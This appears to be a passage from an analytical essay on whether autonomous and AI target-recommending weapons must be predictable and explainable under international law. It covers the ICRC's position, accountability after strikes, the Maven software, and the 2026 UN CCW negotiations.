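The legal role of explanation is clearest after an attack. Kwik and van Engers argue that if investigators can't find out why a weapon hit civilians, the army may be unable to stop it from happening again. The evidence may also be gone, since a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes. To investigate, the army needs sensor data transmitted before impact and a copy of the model to run again. Kwik and van Engers accept that if the army can't find the cause, it can instead prevent a repetition by withdrawing the weapon.

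Blame is harder to assign, because serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge. Kwik and van Engers cite the American case of Michael Coscia, a trader convicted of placing orders that he meant to cancel, in order to mislead other traders. A program placed the orders, and the court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for it to work that way. If he had asked only for profit and the program had learned the tactic by itself, the conviction would have been doubtful. Similarly, a commander could say that nobody knew the munition would attack school buses.

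An explanation produced after the attack would not fill that gap, because discovering in June that the model reacts to roof racks does not show what a commander knew in May. To prove knowledge, a prosecutor would need to show that the commander received a warning before the attack, as the Patriot's operators should have. Kwik and van Engers think that a completely ignorant commander would not be guilty even under the looser standard, which requires only that a person accepted a known risk. That seems too generous, since a commander who activates a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will do has arguably accepted that risk.

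### Blind firing

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion without qualification. In its position paper, it states that an autonomous weapon whose user cannot "understand, predict or explain its output" cannot be used lawfully, because using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". It recommends a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

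The comparison with blind firing shows why a commander must be able to predict what a weapon will hit, since a commander who can't is not directing it at anything. But it doesn't show that explanation is also needed. If years of trials showed that a munition hit only tanks in a given desert, a commander using it there would not be firing blind, even if nobody could explain how it recognised them. The ICRC treats the three abilities together and doesn't argue separately for explanation. The case for explanation after an attack can't supply that argument either, because *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, expressly leaves accountability out of its scope.

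The proposed ban may be milder than it sounds. It covers weapons whose *effects* people cannot sufficiently explain, and an army could often explain an effect ("it struck the truck because the truck matched its target profile") without following the model's calculations. The ban's scope would depend heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. The ICRC has a stronger case against weapons that keep learning after an attack has begun and swarms whose joint behaviour nobody designed, because either may behave differently in an attack than it did when the army tested it.

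### Software that recommends targets

A system that only suggests targets to a person falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Stockholm study that counted 49 autonomous weapons also found 50 such systems, which recognised targets automatically but left the decision to a human operator.

One well-documented example of a learned function is Maven, a Pentagon project that uses computer vision to find objects in drone and satellite images. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US military command for the Middle East, told Bloomberg that such software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. People checked the software's suggestions. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% of the time in snow.

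The ICRC distinguishes a system's predictability, how it will perform in a particular circumstance, from its reliability, how often it fails overall. The figure for snow concerns predictability, and an analyst who knows that figure can ignore the software on a snowy day without knowing why snow causes errors.

Explanation is more useful in a system that suggests targets than in a munition that strikes alone, because a person has to decide whether to accept the suggestion. A box drawn around a supposed tank lets an analyst check the image, just as an outline around a runway lets a pilot check it. A score for a person, built from phone records and movements, cannot be checked by looking, so the analyst would need to see the underlying records. The human check protects civilians only if there is time for it, and the ICRC warned in 2019 that people tend to defer to machines. If an analyst approves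 every suggestion within seconds, the legal difference between advising on targets and selecting them has little practical effect.

### Could automation save civilians?

Kwik and van Engers also report the argument that machines could reduce civilian deaths. Software may aim more accurately, and it does not take revenge, panic or get tired. If an opaque weapon killed fewer civilians than a readable one, requiring readability would mean more civilian deaths. They acknowledge this difficulty but do not say what the right balance is.

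Crash records support the claim that learned systems can make driving safer. Learned weapons might likewise reduce harm to civilians, but nobody has published comparable records for them. Even a lower rate of mistakes per strike would not prove that they do, because the number of strikes could rise. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes and 10 of them hit civilians by mistake. A new system halves the error rate to 5% but finds targets so quickly that the army makes 300 strikes, 15 of which hit civilians by mistake. A fair test would have to count total harm, including harm from strikes that would not have happened without the software.

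### American policy and the UN talks

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive that the Biden administration revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests showing that a weapon works as expected against enemies who adapt, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Meeting most of these requirements depends on foreseeing how the weapon will behave.

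The directive may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a Washington Post investigation. The government had published no new version by late September.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 a group of experts drafted elements of a possible agreement. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft as it stood in August. The draft prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It separately required explainability, along with predictability, reliability and traceability, in a paragraph on the weapon's whole life cycle.

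The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a military target only while it carries troops. Even if a model recognised the bus perfectly and a faithful explanation showed how, people might still not learn that the soldiers had left.

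By early September more than 70 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed on the last day of the session, according to the Xinhua summary, including the requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. IANS reported in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) that a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI was also removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the remaining text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

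The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether to begin negotiations. A coalition of campaign groups counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority weakened its proposal through the last night. At about 2 a.m., the text still called on states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

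The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write that instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

In the meantime, existing law still forbids commanders to use a weapon if they cannot foresee what it will hit, whatever negotiators in Geneva decide about the words "predictable" and "reliable". But each army will continue to decide for itself how much testing such foresight requires, and whether the testing must include an explanation.
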